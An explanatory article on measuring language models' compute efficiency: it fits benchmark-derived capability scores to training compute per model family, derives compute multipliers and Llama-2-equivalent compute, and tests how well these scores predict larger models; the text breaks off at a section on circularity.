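# Compute Efficiency of Language Model Families: Fitting Capability to Training Compute Across Developers

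## Training compute, benchmark scores and model families

The compute efficiency of a language model is the level of ability its developer obtains from a given amount of training computation. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to improve those predictions. More computation generally produces a more able model, but not at a fixed rate. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and end up with models of very different ability because their training recipes differ, meaning their choices of data, architecture, optimiser and post-training.

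Researchers separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of compute by comparing model families, which are sets of models of different sizes that one developer trained by the same recipe. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual example, a family of Meta models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. Although the two largest models use a more efficient variant of the attention mechanism, the recipe was nearly constant. A line fitted to a family's benchmark scores against training compute therefore gives roughly the effect of compute, and the distance between two families' lines gives the effect of the recipe.

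### Counting the operations

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, measures training compute as the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that it takes to train the final version of a system. Pilot runs and abandoned attempts do not count. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and needs only two numbers:

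C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N for each token and 6ND for the whole run. For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

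C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs

Chip time allows a rough check on this figure. Touvron and colleagues report 184,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s for the 7B model. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations a second, so the chips could have performed at most about 2.1 × 10^23 operations in that time. The 6ND estimate is about 40% of that maximum, which is plausible for a large run because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

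The estimate is deliberately rough. Kaplan and colleagues left out the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. By their formula, it adds about a twelfth when that length equals the width of the network, as it does in Llama 2 7B. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, includes a term for this compute and another for the vocabulary, but most work omits both. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies plain 6ND to models as recent as Qwen3, except that N counts only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Parameter count is a poor stand-in for compute. By *ÜberWeb*'s figures, Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, about twenty times the compute of Llama 2 7B for a model that is hardly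 larger.

The 6ND estimate omits some computation, such as the operations a developer uses to generate synthetic training text. It also depends on what developers disclose. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered data on 77 public models but had to leave the compute of Mistral 7B blank because they had no token count for it.

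### Log compute and the logit

In the data of Ruan and colleagues, training compute ranges from 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the smallest Pythia model to 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B, a factor of nearly 50,000, so an ordinary axis would crowd almost every model against the left edge. A better reason for a logarithmic axis is that performance responds to ratios of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, when the developer divides that compute well between model size and training data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whether compute rises from 10^20 to 10^21 or from 10^23 to 10^24. Both steps have the same length on an axis of log10(C). For example, Llama 2 7B sits at 22.92 and Llama 2 70B, with ten times the compute, at 23.92.

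Benchmark scores need a transformation too. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly, which cannot go above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple reason why scores follow an S-shaped curve. A model gets about 0% on a benchmark far too hard for it and about 100% on one far too easy, and in between its score climbs roughly in step with its ability. The logit straightens that S into a line:

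logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 on this scale, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the second cuts wrong answers from eleven in a hundred to one.

A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, therefore rescale multiple-choice scores so that pure guessing counts as zero before taking the logit. With four options, a raw score y becomes (y − 0.25) / 0.75. Llama 2 7B scored 43.8% on MMLU, a four-option test of school and university subjects, which corrects to 25%.

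### One curve for every model

The simplest way to relate benchmark scores to training compute is to fit a single curve through all models. David Owen of Epoch AI did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, which Epoch AI summarised in June 2023 and which appeared as a paper in 2024. It covers 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. The benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks.

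For each benchmark, Owen fitted an S-curve of score against "scaled compute" instead of raw 6ND. Scaled compute is the compute that would reach the same loss as the model if it were divided optimally between parameters and tokens. Owen estimated that loss by putting the model's N and D into an existing scaling law. A model with a poor balance of parameters and tokens therefore has less scaled compute than the FLOPs used to train it. To test the curves, he held out the models with the most scaled compute and predicted their scores from the rest. The average error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating by a factor of ten in scaled compute, and it grew with distance. Individual BIG-Bench tasks were much less regular than the aggregate, although the error stayed under 10% for more than half of them.

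That is a respectable result for forecasting the progress of models in general, but Owen's curve has no term for the family. It predicts the same score for any two models with equal scaled compute, whoever trained them, so differences in recipe appear as scatter around the curve. Ruan and colleagues point to this mixing of families with different efficiencies, and the scatter in their own data is large. Qwen 7B, from Alibaba's first Qwen family, has as many parameters as Llama 2 7B and took 1.2 times the compute, but it scored 59.8% on MMLU against Llama 2 7B's 43.8%. The two models are too similar in size and token count for any correction for proportions to close the gap. Comparing developers requires measuring this scatter, and the later fits do so by giving each family or developer its own term.

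### From many benchmarks to one score

MMLU alone would be a poor basis for that comparison, so the table below adds two other tests from the same dataset. ARC-C is a set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag a model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
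| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 77.7 | −14.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 59.8 | 51.4 | 78.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 87.3 | +16.6 |

Qwen 7B is far ahead of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, level on HellaSwag and slightly behind on ARC-C. A latent capability score reduces a model's benchmark scores to one number, or a few, on the assumption that the benchmarks largely measure something in common. This assumption is reasonable, since Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

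Principal component analysis is one way to do the reduction. It subtracts each benchmark's average and finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. For these nine scores the weights are 0.81 for MMLU, 0.49 for ARC-C and 0.32 for HellaSwag, and they produce the last column of the table. MMLU gets the largest weight because its scores vary most. That column accounts for 89% of the variation in the nine scores, and a second component accounts for the rest. The second component gives MMLU the opposite sign from the other two tests, and Qwen 7B scores highest on it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a much broader and more recent set of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half the variance, though every benchmark listed still had a positive weight in it.

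Principal component analysis needs a complete table, or guesses for the empty cells. Item response theory does not. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it treats capability as an unknown to estimate along with the properties of each test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's latest count, uses the standard form:

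expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

In this formula, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The logit of the expected score is a(θ − d), which is linear in capability. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability has to rise by about 35 index points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

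Because each benchmark has its own difficulty in the fit, two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on one scale, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Classical item response theory instead works question by question, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does. Because Ho and colleagues' fit uses averages, splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight.

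The units of a capability scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its discrimination to one, whereas Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A half-point gap between families can't be interpreted without knowing the scale, which is a good reason to convert such gaps into compute.

### The compute multiplier

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with log compute within each of two families, A and B, and that both lines have the same slope w:

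score = w × log10(C) + b

The slope w is the gain in score from ten times the compute, and the intercept b is the level of the family's line. If B has the higher intercept, A needs more compute to reach the same score. Setting the two scores equal gives

w × log10(C_A) + b_A = w × log10(C_B) + b_B

log10(C_A / C_B) = (b_B − b_A) / w = Δb / w

and therefore

multiplier = C_A / C_B = 10^(Δb/w)

With w = 1.0 and Δb = 0.3, the multiplier is 10^0.3, or about 2, so family A needs about twice the compute of family B to reach the same score, at every level of capability. The arbitrary units cancel because Δb and w are in the same units. Mertens and colleagues use this formula for developers and release periods. Ho and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the multiplier becomes e^(Δb/k), where the slope k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7).

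A multiplier is much more sensitive to the slope than it looks, because the slope is in the exponent. If w were 0.5 in the example, the same gap of 0.3 would give a factor of 4.

The two Llama 2 models in the table differ in compute by exactly a factor of ten, so the slope on the first component is about 31 per tenfold increase in compute. At Qwen 7B's compute, the Llama 2 line is at −12.1 and Qwen 7B is at −2.1, a gap of 10. One model can't establish the Qwen family's slope, but if it is the same as Llama 2's, the multiplier is 10^(10/31), or about 2.1. The same calculation on single benchmarks gives 3.4 for MMLU, 1.0 for HellaSwag and 0.6 for ARC-C, where Llama 2 would be more efficient. An efficiency gap between two families is therefore specific to the tests used to measure it. If the slopes differ, the gap also changes with compute, and no single multiplier can describe it.

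## Fitting a separate line for each model family

Ruan and colleagues set out the family-by-family fit using 77 base models from 21 families. They gave each family its own slope and intercept, and the slopes differed. They wanted to forecast benchmark results without training new models, which required pooling families that turn compute into ability at very different rates, so comparing the families was a by-product.

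### Three equations

The fit assumes that a few underlying abilities lie behind all benchmark scores. For a model m, the capability vector S is a short list of numbers, one for each ability (three in most of the paper). Three equations tie it to benchmark scores, to training compute and to any further task:

benchmark equation: B_i ≈ γ_i · S

family equation: S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

task equation: logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α

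The benchmark equation gives a model's score B on benchmark i as a weighted sum of the model's abilities, with weights γ_i. The family equation makes these abilities rise linearly with log compute. The slope θ_f and intercept ν_f are specific to family f, and each is a vector with one entry per ability. The task equation gives the score Y on a new task as an S-curve of another weighted sum of the abilities, with weights β and constant α.

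Only the family equation has the subscript f, so two models with the same S should do equally well on every task, whoever made them and however much compute they took. Families differ only in how much compute they need to reach a given S. Ruan and colleagues tested this strong assumption by predicting the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones.

Putting the family equation into the task equation gives an ordinary compute curve for each family:

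logit(Y) ≈ β · (θ_f log C + ν_f) + α = w_f log C + b_f

where w_f = β · θ_f and b_f = β · ν_f + α. A family's slope and intercept therefore depend on the task, because β does. Code and arithmetic can put the same two families in a different order.

### From a score table to twelve lines

The score table has 77 rows and eight columns, one for each benchmark. Besides MMLU, ARC-C and HellaSwag, the benchmarks are Winogrande (resolving an ambiguous reference in a sentence), XWinograd (the same task in several languages), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (writing short programs). Ruan and colleagues took most of the scores from public leaderboards and ran the missing evaluations themselves.

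Less than 1% of the cells remained empty. The procedure first fills them with each benchmark's average, then runs a principal component analysis, replaces the filled-in values with those implied by the first component, and repeats the last two steps until the values stabilize. The gaps are clustered, and all four Falcon models lack a HumanEval score, so part of Falcon's line depends on coding scores inferred from the other tests.

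The next step extracts three principal components without first rescaling the benchmarks to equal spread, so the tests on which models vary most again count for more. In the first component, GSM8K has a weight of 0.55, MMLU 0.45, HellaSwag 0.38, HumanEval 0.35, ARC-C 0.34, Winogrande 0.24, XWinograd 0.21 and TruthfulQA 0.08. This component explains nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and all three explain about 97%. A large common factor is to be expected because the table runs from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, which is at chance on MMLU, to Llama 3 70B.

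S is calculated directly from observed scores, so any model with benchmark results has one, even if its developer publishes nothing about compute. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows families to differ, but treats capabilities as hidden quantities that underlie correlated scores.

In the last step, Ruan and colleagues computed 6ND for every model with a known parameter count and token count, then regressed the components on its logarithm separately for each family. They show results for twelve families. Each row of the table below gives the fitted line for the first component as a function of x, the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs, so x = 2 means 10^23 FLOPs. The last column is the highest MMLU score in the family, in percent.

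| Family | Models | Line for the first component | R² | Best MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4 | 0.58x − 1.29 | 0.96 | 60 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.52x − 0.92 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 0.43x − 0.52 | 0.97 | 77 |
| Llama | 4 | 0.38x − 0.64 | 0.98 | 64 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.32x − 0.24 | 0.96 | 77 |
| Falcon | 4 | 0.29x − 0.44 | 0.94 | 70 |
| StarCoder | 4 | 0.19x − 0.60 | 0.97 | 32 |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.17x − 0.42 | 0.99 | 27 |
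| BLOOM | 5 | 0.17x − 0.47 | 0.98 | 31 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 5 | 0.17x − 0.43 | 0.95 | 27 |
| XGLM | 4 | 0.16x − 0.53 | 0.99 | 28 |
| OPT | 8 | 0.13x − 0.41 | 0.98 | 27 |

Seven of the nine families missing from the figure have only one or two models. The other two, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder, are missing even though each has three models with known compute.

### What an R² above 0.9 is worth

R² is the share of the variation within a family that its line accounts for. It exceeds 0.9 in all twelve families and averages 0.97, which Ruan and colleagues take as support for the family equation. These values are less impressive than they look, because a line has two free parameters and nine of the twelve families have only three to five models. If score and compute were unrelated and the noise were normally distributed, a family of three models would still have an R² above 0.9 about one time in five,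 a family of four about one time in twenty, and a family of eight about three times in ten thousand.

Nobody doubts that scores rise with compute, so the more useful question is how well the data fix the slope. The standard error of a slope follows from R² and the number of models n:

standard error = slope × √((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2)))

For Qwen, with three models and an R² of 0.96, the standard error is 0.065 on a slope of 0.32. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, from about −0.5 to 1.15, so the fit barely constrains the slope despite the high R². The intervals are 0.38 ± 0.17 for the original Llama family (four models), 0.43 ± 0.09 for Qwen1.5 (seven), and 0.17 ± 0.02 for Pythia (eight). Llama 2's R² rounds to 1.00, so its interval can't be calculated exactly, but it could be as wide as 0.52 ± 0.47.

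A high R² does not establish that the relationship is linear either. Llama 2's 7B, 13B and 70B models score 43.8, 54.3 and 69.8% on MMLU. The score rises by 39 points per tenfold increase in compute between 7B and 13B, but by only 21 between 13B and 70B. A straight line fitted to the three scores still has an R² of 0.98. The first component is also not much closer to linear than most of the benchmarks it combines. The average R² within families is 0.96 for ARC-C and Winogrande and 0.95 for HellaSwag, though only 0.71 for MMLU, on which the weaker families stay at chance level.

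The case for straight lines therefore rests on Pythia, OPT and Qwen1.5, which have seven or eight models each. That evidence is good but limited. Pythia's line has an R² of 0.99 over a range of compute spanning a factor of about 170. But a line that fits a family well may still predict it poorly. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from compute within a single family typically required at least five models. For each of the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the predictions were accurate on one task and poor on another.

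The lower components are less regular. For the second, R² is 0.97 in Llama 2 but 0.47 in Llama, 0.08 in Qwen1.5 and zero in Falcon. Some of these low values don't indicate a poor fit, since a flat line has an R² near zero however well it fits, and the Qwen1.5 slope is only 0.01. But with values this low, R² can't confirm the family equation for every ability.

Fitting one line to a family also assumes that its models were trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues list among their limitations that models of one family may differ in efficiency and in how they scale, and that their assumptions ignore this. The family equation cannot represent such differences because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the method, one set of coefficients applies to the entire family. Ruan and colleagues' own data include several families whose models were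 trained differently. Falcon's four models, from smallest to largest, were trained on 0.35, 1.5, 1.0 and 3.5 trillion tokens. Qwen1.5's smaller models were trained on 2.4 trillion, its middle ones on 4 trillion and its largest on 3 trillion. The CodeLlama models are Llama 2 models with further training on code, and their compute counts both stages. If a developer improves its data between the small and the large model of a family, the slope includes the resulting gain, which is then wrongly attributed to compute.

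### Steep lines and strong families

Ruan and colleagues suggest reading θ_f as the compute efficiency of family f. The table makes me-too readings of that kind risky.

A family's slope rises with its level of ability. No model in the six families with slopes below 0.2 scored above 32% on MMLU, while the six families with slopes of 0.29 or more each have a model that scored near 60% or higher.

This happens because the first component is a weighted sum of raw scores, with no logit transform, and the eight benchmarks respond at different stages. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, HellaSwag rises from 27 to 70% and supplies about half of the gain in the first component, while MMLU supplies almost none. Llama 2's first component rises by 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute, of which HellaSwag contributes only 0.04 and MMLU 0.12. GSM8K, whose scores are missing from the published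 table, must account for most of the remainder, about 0.22 by subtraction. The slope therefore mostly measures progress at completing sentences in a weak family, and progress in maths and general knowledge in a strong one.

The choice of score can widen the contrast further. On the first principal component, Llama 2's slope is four times OPT's. When Ruan and colleagues instead used a factorisation that allows only non-negative weights, the slopes on the leading component were 33.1 for Llama 2 and 3.4 for OPT, a ratio of nearly ten. These ratios don't mean that Meta's recipe for Llama 2 was four or ten times as efficient as its recipe for OPT.

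*AI Cartography* (2026) also reports uneven slopes, in a regression whose slope could vary with the benchmark, contributor, deployment and architecture. The standard deviation of the slope was 94.4% of its average. That figure combines differences between benchmarks with differences between groups of models, so it does not isolate the effect of family, but it is a reason not to quote a single slope for all models and benchmarks.

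### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's capability back into compute by calculating how many FLOPs a reference family would need to match it. This is the model's reference-equivalent compute.

The derivation takes two lines. Let P = β · S + α be a model's fitted capability on some task. Within the reference family, P is a straight line in log compute:

P = w_ref × log(C) + b_ref

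Solving for the compute at which the reference family reaches the same P gives

log(C_equivalent) = (P − b_ref) / w_ref

Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 as the reference family because they considered it the most representative and widely used open family of its time. The formula uses compute figures only for that family, so the model being compared needs only benchmark scores.

GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, makes a convenient example because the published formula leaves GSM8K itself out of the inputs:

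P = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

Scores are expressed as fractions. The Llama 2 line for this task is P = 2.04x − 5.53. Qwen 7B's scores give P = −0.19, so x = (−0.19 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.62, or 4.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. Alibaba used 1.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, so Llama 2 would need about four times as much compute to match Qwen 7B on this task. As a check, the same calculation for Llama 2 7B gives 8.0 × 10^22 FLOPs, close to the actual 8.4 × 10^22.

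A model's Llama-2-equivalent compute is different for each task because the formula's benchmark weights change with the task. For two-digit multiplication, the formula relies on HumanEval and XWinograd instead of MMLU, and Qwen 7B's Llama-2-equivalent compute falls to 3.1 × 10^23.

### One gap, many multipliers

Suppose now that the task is settled and the lines are exact. A gap between two families still has no single value if their slopes differ. Take two invented families, with x = log10 C this time counted in plain FLOPs:

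family A: S = 1.0 (x − 23)

family B: S = 0.8 (x − 23) + 0.3

Solving each for x gives the compute that it needs to reach capability S:

x_A = 23 + S

x_B = 23 + (S − 0.3) / 0.8

log10(C_A / C_B) = x_A − x_B = 0.375 − 0.25 S

At S = 0, family A needs 10^23 FLOPs and family B needs 4.2 × 10^22, which is 2.4 times less. At S = 1.5, both need 3.2 × 10^24. At S = 2, A needs 10^25 and B needs 1.33 times more. B is therefore more efficient than A for small models but less efficient for large ones, and its 2.4-fold advantage holds only at S = 0.

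Qwen and Llama 2 behave in the same way. With the lines from the table, the factor by which Llama 2 would need more compute than Qwen is

log10(multiplier) = ((0.32x − 0.24) + 0.92) / 0.52 − x ≈ 1.31 − 0.38x

The intercepts, −0.24 and −0.92, imply a multiplier of 20 at 10^21 FLOPs, which is a hundred times less compute than Qwen 7B used and far from any model in either family. The multiplier falls to 3.5 at 10^23 FLOPs and 1.9 at 5 × 10^23, and the lines cross at about 2.5 × 10^24, beyond the largest model of either family. When the slopes differ, the intercepts compare the families' efficiency only at the compute level the analyst chose as zero.

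### Where Llama, Qwen and Mistral lie

The table below applies this calculation to the first component at two amounts of compute, both within or at the edge of each family's range. Each multiplier is the compute Llama 2 would need to match the capability of the family in that row, divided by that family's compute.

| Family | Compute range (FLOPs) | Multiplier at 10^23 | Multiplier at 5 × 10^23 |
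|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.0 × 10^22 to 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7.2 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Both Qwen families lie above both Llama families at these amounts of compute. The advantage at 10^23 is larger than the 2.1 estimated earlier for Qwen 7B from three benchmarks, partly because the eight benchmarks include coding, where Qwen 7B scores 32% and Llama 2 7B scores 13%. The order within each pair is much less certain. Llama and Llama 2 tie at 10^23 and Llama 2 leads above it, but that depends on two slopes whose intervals overlap widely. Qwen's lead over Qwen1.5 at 10^23 depends on a slope that three models barely constrain.

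Compute is known for every Llama and Qwen model in the dataset. Llama 3 has only two models, at 7.2 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, so a line fitted to them passes through both and its fit can't be tested. Llama 3 8B took nearly as much compute as Llama 2 70B. It scores slightly lower on MMLU (66% against 70%) and higher on HumanEval (38% against 30%).

Mistral has no line because the dataset includes only two of its models, Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B, and lacks token counts for both. When Ruan and colleagues plot the first component against compute, they put both models in a separate column marked as not available. Most of the models with known compute follow a clear common pattern in that plot, and Microsoft's Phi models are the obvious exception.

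The two models' benchmark scores are public, however, so the published formulas give them a Llama-2-equivalent compute:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOPs) | Equivalent, GSM8K with chain of thought | Equivalent, two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Mistral 7B | unknown | 4.7 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
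| Mixtral 8x7B | unknown | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^23 |

On these tasks, Mistral 7B performs about as well as a Llama 2 model with between 30 and 40 billion parameters would. Estimating its compute efficiency also requires its training compute, which is unknown. If Mistral trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, its compute was about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOPs and the GSM8K multiplier is 5.4. If it used 8 trillion, the multiplier is 1.4, and most of the model's advantage over Llama 2 7B comes from more training.

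## What a latent capability score adds to training compute

Mistral 7B's Llama-2-equivalent compute is calculated entirely from benchmark scores. Such a conversion is useful only if a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its results on others at least as well as its real training compute does. Ruan and colleagues tested this by using smaller models' results to predict those of larger models, with the capability score, training compute, or number of parameters as the predictor.

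### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

They fitted each curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs) and tested it on the other 30. The three curves have the same S-shape and differ in what goes into them:

logit(Y) = w × log(N) + b

logit(Y) = w × log(C) + b

logit(Y) = β · S + α

In the first two, w and b are the same for every family, as in Owen's earlier curve. The third is the task equation, with three principal components in S. The components came only from the 47 training models, so the fit used no information about the test models.

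The tasks were GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and four single BIG-Bench tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, two-digit multiplication and three-digit subtraction. Earlier researchers had called these four "emergent", meaning that small models score at chance and the ability seems to appear suddenly at some larger scale. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute, because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores.

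They report mean squared errors. The table gives the square roots in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical prediction missed.

| Task | Parameters | Training compute | Capability score, one component | Capability score, three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with chain of thought | 44 | 19 | 14 | 7 |
| Word unscrambling | 27 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Persian questions | 16 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
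| Two-digit multiplication | 53 | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 72 | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| BBH with chain of thought | 33 | 6 | not reported | 10 |

Parameter count is the worst predictor on every task, as expected, since it doesn't include the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B but was trained on fifty times as many tokens. Training compute is a better predictor, and the three-component capability score has at most half the error of the compute curve on the first five tasks.

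The exception is BBH with chain of thought, where the compute curve was off by 6 points and the capability score by 10. Ruan and colleagues suggest that compute did well because the BBH result averages over many tasks, which removes noise. That would fit Owen's finding that aggregate BIG-Bench scores follow compute much more regularly than scores on single tasks do. The capability score may therefore help most in predicting performance on individual tasks.

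The choice of cutoff does not matter much. Ruan and colleagues repeated the four BIG-Bench comparisons while varying the share of held-out models from 60% down to 5%, once splitting the models by compute and once by accuracy. The three-component score had the lower overall error in seven of the eight resulting comparisons. The exception was Persian questions with the models split by compute, probably because few of the smaller models score above chance on that task, which leaves little data for fitting the curve.

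Two features of the design favour the capability score. Three components were chosen partly because of how well they predicted the test models, and adding a fourth raised the test error on all nine tasks where the two versions were compared. More importantly, the compute curve has no family term, so the capability score is compared with a single curve for all families, which is a weak baseline given how far apart the family lines lie. Later fits predict from both compute and a family term.

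### Twenty models released after the fit

A cleaner test uses models that did not exist when the researchers made these choices. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then collected 20 newer base models from eight families up to 1 September. These included Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which is several times larger than any Llama model in the fit.

With the newer models in the test set, the typical error on GSM8K with chain of thought rose from 7 to 8 points for the capability score and from 19 to 21 for the compute curve. On Persian questions, the capability score's error rose from 4 to 6 and the compute curve's from 10 to 14. On multiplication, the capability score's error fell from 11 to 10, while the compute curve's rose from 33 to 35. The least successful forecast was for GSM8K without chain of thought, where the capability score's error nearly doubled, from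 2.7 to 5.1 points, but was still well below the compute curve's 9.4.

The same approach worked on three harder benchmarks. Its typical errors, compared with those from using compute, were 3 points versus 5 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 5 versus 11 on the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, and 4 versus 16 on BBH. The GPQA gap is less impressive than it looks, because the models in the plot scored below about 25%, which limited how large the errors could be.

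Ruan and colleagues fixed the formulas in advance, so they could not tune them to the new models. But the formulas take benchmark scores as input, so the researchers still had to test each new model on the standard benchmarks before they could predict anything about it. In July 2024 they added a clarification to the paper that the predictions use standard benchmark results, not training FLOPs. The preregistered formulas can predict roughly what a model will score on a ninth benchmark given its scores on eight others, but they cannot predict how good the next model will be.

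### Where the advantage comes from

If the family equation holds exactly, anyone who knows a model's family, its compute, and the family's slope and intercept can calculate its capability score, S. In that ideal case, S adds nothing useful for the task beyond compute and a family label. It can add something only when the ideal case fails, which can happen in at least four ways.

First, a family's parameters are usually unknown. Of the 21 families, six (Llama 3, Qwen, Yi, CodeLlama, Mistral and Mixtral) have no model below the compute cutoff, and four more (Llama 2, Gemma, MPT and StarCoder2) have only one. These ten families supply 19 of the 30 test models, and none has enough models in the training data to fit a family line. A few benchmark results can supply the missing information. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the published formula predicts 16% for Llama 2 7B and 45% for Qwen 7B. The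 two models' compute differs by a factor of only 1.2, so the fitted compute curve's predictions for them differ by less than three percentage points.

Microsoft's Phi models are the extreme case. Phi-1.5 took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs by the 6ND estimate, about a seventieth of the compute of Llama 2 7B, and matches it on MMLU (43.9% against 43.8%). Pythia 1B took more compute than Phi-1.5 and scored 24%, about what guessing would get. A pooled compute curve must badly mispredict at least one of these models. The capability score is based on results, so it places Phi-1.5 near Llama 2 7B in general knowledge without using the fact that Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic text.

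Second, models in a family do not fall exactly on the family's line. Falcon 7B scored 28% on MMLU, and Falcon 40B, with 3.8 times the compute, scored 57%. Some of that jump comes from scale and some may come from differences in training. Each model has its own capability score, which reflects the jump without separating these causes, whereas a family line spreads the difference over the whole range.

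The third case is models whose training compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues applied the method to post-trained models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks that test models as agents on tasks with many steps. They held out the best tenth of the models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. A compute curve could not make these predictions because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' training compute. The test is small, though, with only one or two models held out on each benchmark. When the researchers held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the extrapolation somewhat underestimated the strongest ones.

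Finally, the capability score, unlike compute, can have several dimensions. Further training on code raised CodeLlama 7B's total compute to about a quarter above that of Llama 2 7B. Its HumanEval score rose from 13% to 34%, while its MMLU score fell from 44% to 31%. Neither compute nor a single score for general capability can track both changes.

The table above confirms that much of the gain comes from the extra dimensions. With one component, the capability score predicted word unscrambling worse than compute did (an error of 16 points against 11) and subtraction far worse (60 against 27). Adding the second and third components reversed both results. On AgentBench, the error fell from about 7.5 points with one component to 1.5 with three. This is a problem for ranking families by one score, because a one-component score sometimes predicts worse than compute does.

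### Predicting benchmarks from benchmarks

The obvious objection is that the method is circular. A model that does well on some tests does well on similar ones, so a predictor based on results from similar tests will beat one that is not.

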